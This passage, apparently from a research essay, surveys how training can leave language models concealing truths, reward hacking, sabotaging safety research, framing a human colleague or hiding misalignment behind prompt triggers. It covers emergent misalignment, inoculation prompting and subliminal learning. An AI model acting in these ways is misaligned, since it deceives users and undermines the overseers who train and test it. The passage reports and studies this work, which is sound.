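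Shkolnikov also varied whether misleading Amy was profitable. In some versions a truthful report would cost the trading system its profits, and in others a concealing report would. An instruction to maximise returns increased concealment in both cases. The increase was 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when the truth would lose the profits, and 3 and 4 points when concealment would. A model pursuing profit should have concealed less when concealment would lose money. The comparison is only exploratory, because the models often failed check questions about which report would lose the money and so may not have understood the incentive.

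A further experiment tested where a concealing strategy comes from. In one condition, the model was told to protect its gains and that naming the source would forfeit them. Models concealed much more when also told to describe the trade as the result of public analysis, by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that a motive and an opportunity did not substitute for a ready-made strategy, but leaves open where the models got any strategy the prompt had not supplied.

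These results are the most direct evidence here that a model's preference for a falsehood can depend on whether the falsehood would mislead someone, but they do not show that training rewarded misleading people. Both models were trained on large amounts of text in which people hide things from those who don't know them, and may have acquired the tendency before any of their answers were rewarded. Gemma's 33 points could come from that text, from instruction tuning, from preference training or from all three. A model may also keep the tendency after training stops rewarding it, so the absence of a current reward would not show that the tendency is absent.

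Running the same test at successive stages of training would help show whether reward produced the difference. If the pretrained model already conceals more from an ignorant Amy than from an informed one, and the gap is as large as in the finished model, reward did not produce it. If the gap first appears during preference training, the developer could repeat that training twice from the same starting point, once with raters who can check the answers and once with raters who can't. If the gap grew only with the raters who couldn't check, it would be hard to explain unless the tendency to conceal had earned reward from what those raters missed.

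## Features learned without being rewarded

A tendency to conceal things can grow during preference training even if no rater rewards an answer for concealing something. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a rewarded answer more probable also changes the policy's answers to questions that never came up in training.

The size of this side effect follows from the policy-gradient update. Suppose the algorithm gives a reward R to an answer y and takes a small step. The log-probability of another answer y′, to a different prompt, then changes by approximately

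α (R − b) ∇log p(y) · ∇log p(y′)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. The sum is positive if the changes that make y more probable mostly make y′ more probable too. The formula does not contain the reward that y′ would earn, so y′ can become more common even if every rater would reject it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping combinations of parameters, so such side effects may be common.

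An update that changes behavior on other prompts is like a gene with two effects, but natural selection also acts on the gene's side effect, as when it selects against small abdomens in female flour beetles. Reward training scores only responses to the prompts in its batches. If rewarding invented surveys about lakes leads the policy to invent studies about medicines, and no batch contains a medical question, training won't penalize the invented studies. A gene variant passes to offspring whole, whereas an update changes many parameters slightly, and later updates can undo part of that change.

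### Training the tone and getting the errors

A developer can test whether training a model's tone also changes its accuracy by measuring its errors afterwards. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while saying the same thing, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

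Two of the models also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so the training procedure alone did not cause the warm models' rise in errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rates still rose by 7.0 points with length held fixed.

If the rewrites kept the content, nothing in this training favoured errors. But rewrites often change more than they should, and some of the warm ones may have softened corrections, in which case the models learned part of their leniency directly from the rewrites. The models learned by imitation, without any reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often preference training has the same effect.

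Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced sycophancy by training a small model on examples that contained no false agreement. In each example, the user proposes a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the problem. After training, the model confirmed wrong answers as well. Agreeing with the user and agreeing with a correct user always occurred together in the examples, as pumping and thumping do in a heart, and the model learned the broader habit.

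### From one subject to others

Training on bad answers in one subject can make a model less honest in others. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions. This did not happen when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that the rate of such misbehaviour on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20 per cent. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

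*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests specifically for dishonesty by comparing what a model says when asked plainly with what it says when the situation gives it a reason to lie. On one test, a small Llama model scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. The scores for wrong and correct medical advice were 38.0 and 55.1. But wrong mathematics did not lower honesty on another of the tests, and on a separate benchmark, a model trained on severely insecure code deceived in 26.8 per cent of cases, almost exactly the rate before training.

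These models also learned by imitation, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got a similar result with rewards in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with an automatic grader that favoured inaccurate answers in one field, such as law or car maintenance. As training went on, the model gave more answers that showed malicious intent or promoted crime on 44 unrelated test prompts. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. Models rewarded for inaccurate advice mentioned such personas on far more prompts than models rewarded for accurate advice.

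Another source of the effect is *reward hacking*, earning reward without doing the intended task. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tests also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran.

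Misalignment scores rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. One of the misalignment tests lets the model invent a compliance violation and blame it on a human colleague. The training reward depended on passing programming tests, never on framing anyone. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when a model learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It deceived more and undermined oversight more, but did not become broadly malicious.

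### Changing the instruction

Developers can change what a model learns from an answer without changing the answer. They can do this with *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which shares its main title with another paper, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered without them, but often still in Spanish.

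Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code, but almost all of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A similarly worded placebo instruction that made no mention of flawed code did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy in their arithmetic model by stating in the training prompts that the user was correct, whereas unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" worked poorly. The method can be fragile, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

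Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. This is consistent with the gradient for a chosen token, which is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, its gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters are still surprising, so they get most of the update. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five comparisons.

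An update reinforces an answer as a reply to a particular prompt. Its effect on the model's behavior with other prompts depends on how probable the original prompt had already made that answer. If two developers give the same reward to an answer that cites an invented survey, but only one developer's prompt asked for a made-up source, their models could learn different policies.

Jose and Stastny tried inoculation in reward training by telling the model that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. In reward training the model writes its own answers, so the instruction may have changed the answers as well as what the model learned from them. The imitation experiments avoid this problem because the answers are fixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and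 colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

Teaching the model the same idea beforehand did not reduce its misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and it then spoke favourably of reward hacking. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about a behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of what else it will learn when training rewards that behaviour.

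### Preferences carried by numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a feature from training data that have no visible relation to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. In one, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats. Cloud and colleagues proposed that if teacher and student begin with the same parameters, training the student to match the teacher's numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher's other habits.

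Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the starting point matters in small models, with an untreated control for each comparison. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 per cent of students preferred the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models were pretrained from different starting parameters, with the data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. The preference could pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models for any of three animals.

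The numbers were more closely related to the animals than they look. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher produced each number. Students in one model family still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, compared with only 5 to 36 per cent in another. Where the effect survived, the teacher's preference had evidently changed how often it produced particular numbers.

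Related preferences also change together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how a teacher's trait changes the probability of each possible answer from the student, and finds clusters of similar traits. For example, a teacher that favours emerald can make its student more likely to name related colours. Biologists similarly measure which traits change together when breeders select for one.

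A model's preference for a particular animal is not deceptive. But developers often train models on other models' answers, and a model trained this way might still learn the tendency to produce falsehoods even if every visible falsehood is removed from those answers.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a reward that was 1 or 0 at random, regardless of its answers. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The share of solutions containing Python code rose from 65 to 95.6 per cent.

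The model could not run the code it wrote. In one example from Shao and colleagues, it writes a short program to find the distance between two points, then writes "output" and a long decimal number. The number is correct, but a reader could easily believe that the program had produced it. Although Shao and colleagues measured accuracy and not what readers believed, a feature that could mislead them became nearly universal while the reward was random.

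A random reward has no covariance with any feature on average, so the basic policy-gradient update should favour none. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to *clipping*, a part of the GRPO algorithm that limits the proportion by which a token's probability can grow in one update. With a limit of 20 per cent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. The behaviours the policy already produces most often can therefore gain the most. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, code no longer became more common in the same way, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

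Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too weak to explain the higher scores, but agree that it makes the policy's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in other model families. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, whereas a Llama model could complete 3.8 per cent. Earlier exposure to the problems would help explain the higher scores, but a random reward still did not select for code.

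Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems, so memorised tests cannot fully explain the gains. They also trained two versions of one model, saved shortly before and after a change in its training data, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average from one set of answers and 13.7 from another, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The update therefore depended on the model being trained as well as on the answers and rewards.

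In this case there was selection of code without selection for anything. Code was not a free-rider, because there was no rewarded feature for it to accompany. This also differs from genetic drift, which has no preferred direction. If a policy already had a strong habit of inventing sources, clipping might strengthen it too, however carefully the developer designed the reward.

### When correcting the reward is not enough

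A misleading feature can be widespread, stable and harmful even if training never selected for it. The tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment may be an example, because no one read them during training. A developer who looks for the reward that favoured such a feature may find none to correct.

Even if the developer corrects the reward for an accompanying feature, the new reward applies only to answers the policy gives during training. Suppose rewarding invented surveys about lakes had led the policy to invent studies about medicines. Penalising the surveys would then affect the medical answers only through parameters that both kinds of answer share.

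Further training on harmless data may sometimes be enough to remove misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment a model had acquired from insecure code. This could work even when the data had nothing to do with the misbehaviour, which suggests that corrections, like faults, can spread through shared parameters.

But a model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the prompt. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models that otherwise behaved well could still misbehave broadly when given the instruction "You write insecure code", although it did not ask for broad misbehaviour. A developer who has corrected a reward should therefore also test the policy on prompts that resemble the original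 training.

### Rewards that nobody measured

Some of these features may have helped earn reward after all. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in models trained on bad advice. If a similar persona made inaccurate answers more likely while a grader was rewarding inaccuracy, it helped earn the reward, so there was selection for it. Suggesting bank robbery to someone who needs money would then be a by-product of the persona, as thumping is a by-product of a heart that pumps.

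On this reading, training selected for a tendency inside the network but not for its effects on unrelated prompts. On the functional account, misleading answers to those prompts would still count as errors. Producing false answers in training would not by itself make deception the persona's function, because the grader openly favoured inaccuracy and the persona did not have to fool anyone.

The inoculation experiments show that the wider misbehaviour was not necessary for the narrow behaviour. Without it, Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code, and Jose and Stastny's kept cheating. The wider misbehaviour could still have helped in the runs without the added instruction, just as a citation can persuade a rater who would also have accepted an exact figure. The coin-toss experiment rules out a hidden reward of this kind, because the reward did not depend on the answer.

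A developer could test the persona explanation by weakening the persona throughout reward training. If the model then learned to give the rewarded answers more slowly, the persona had probably helped to earn reward. If it learned them just as quickly and the wider misbehaviour disappeared, the persona had probably been learned without helping to earn reward.
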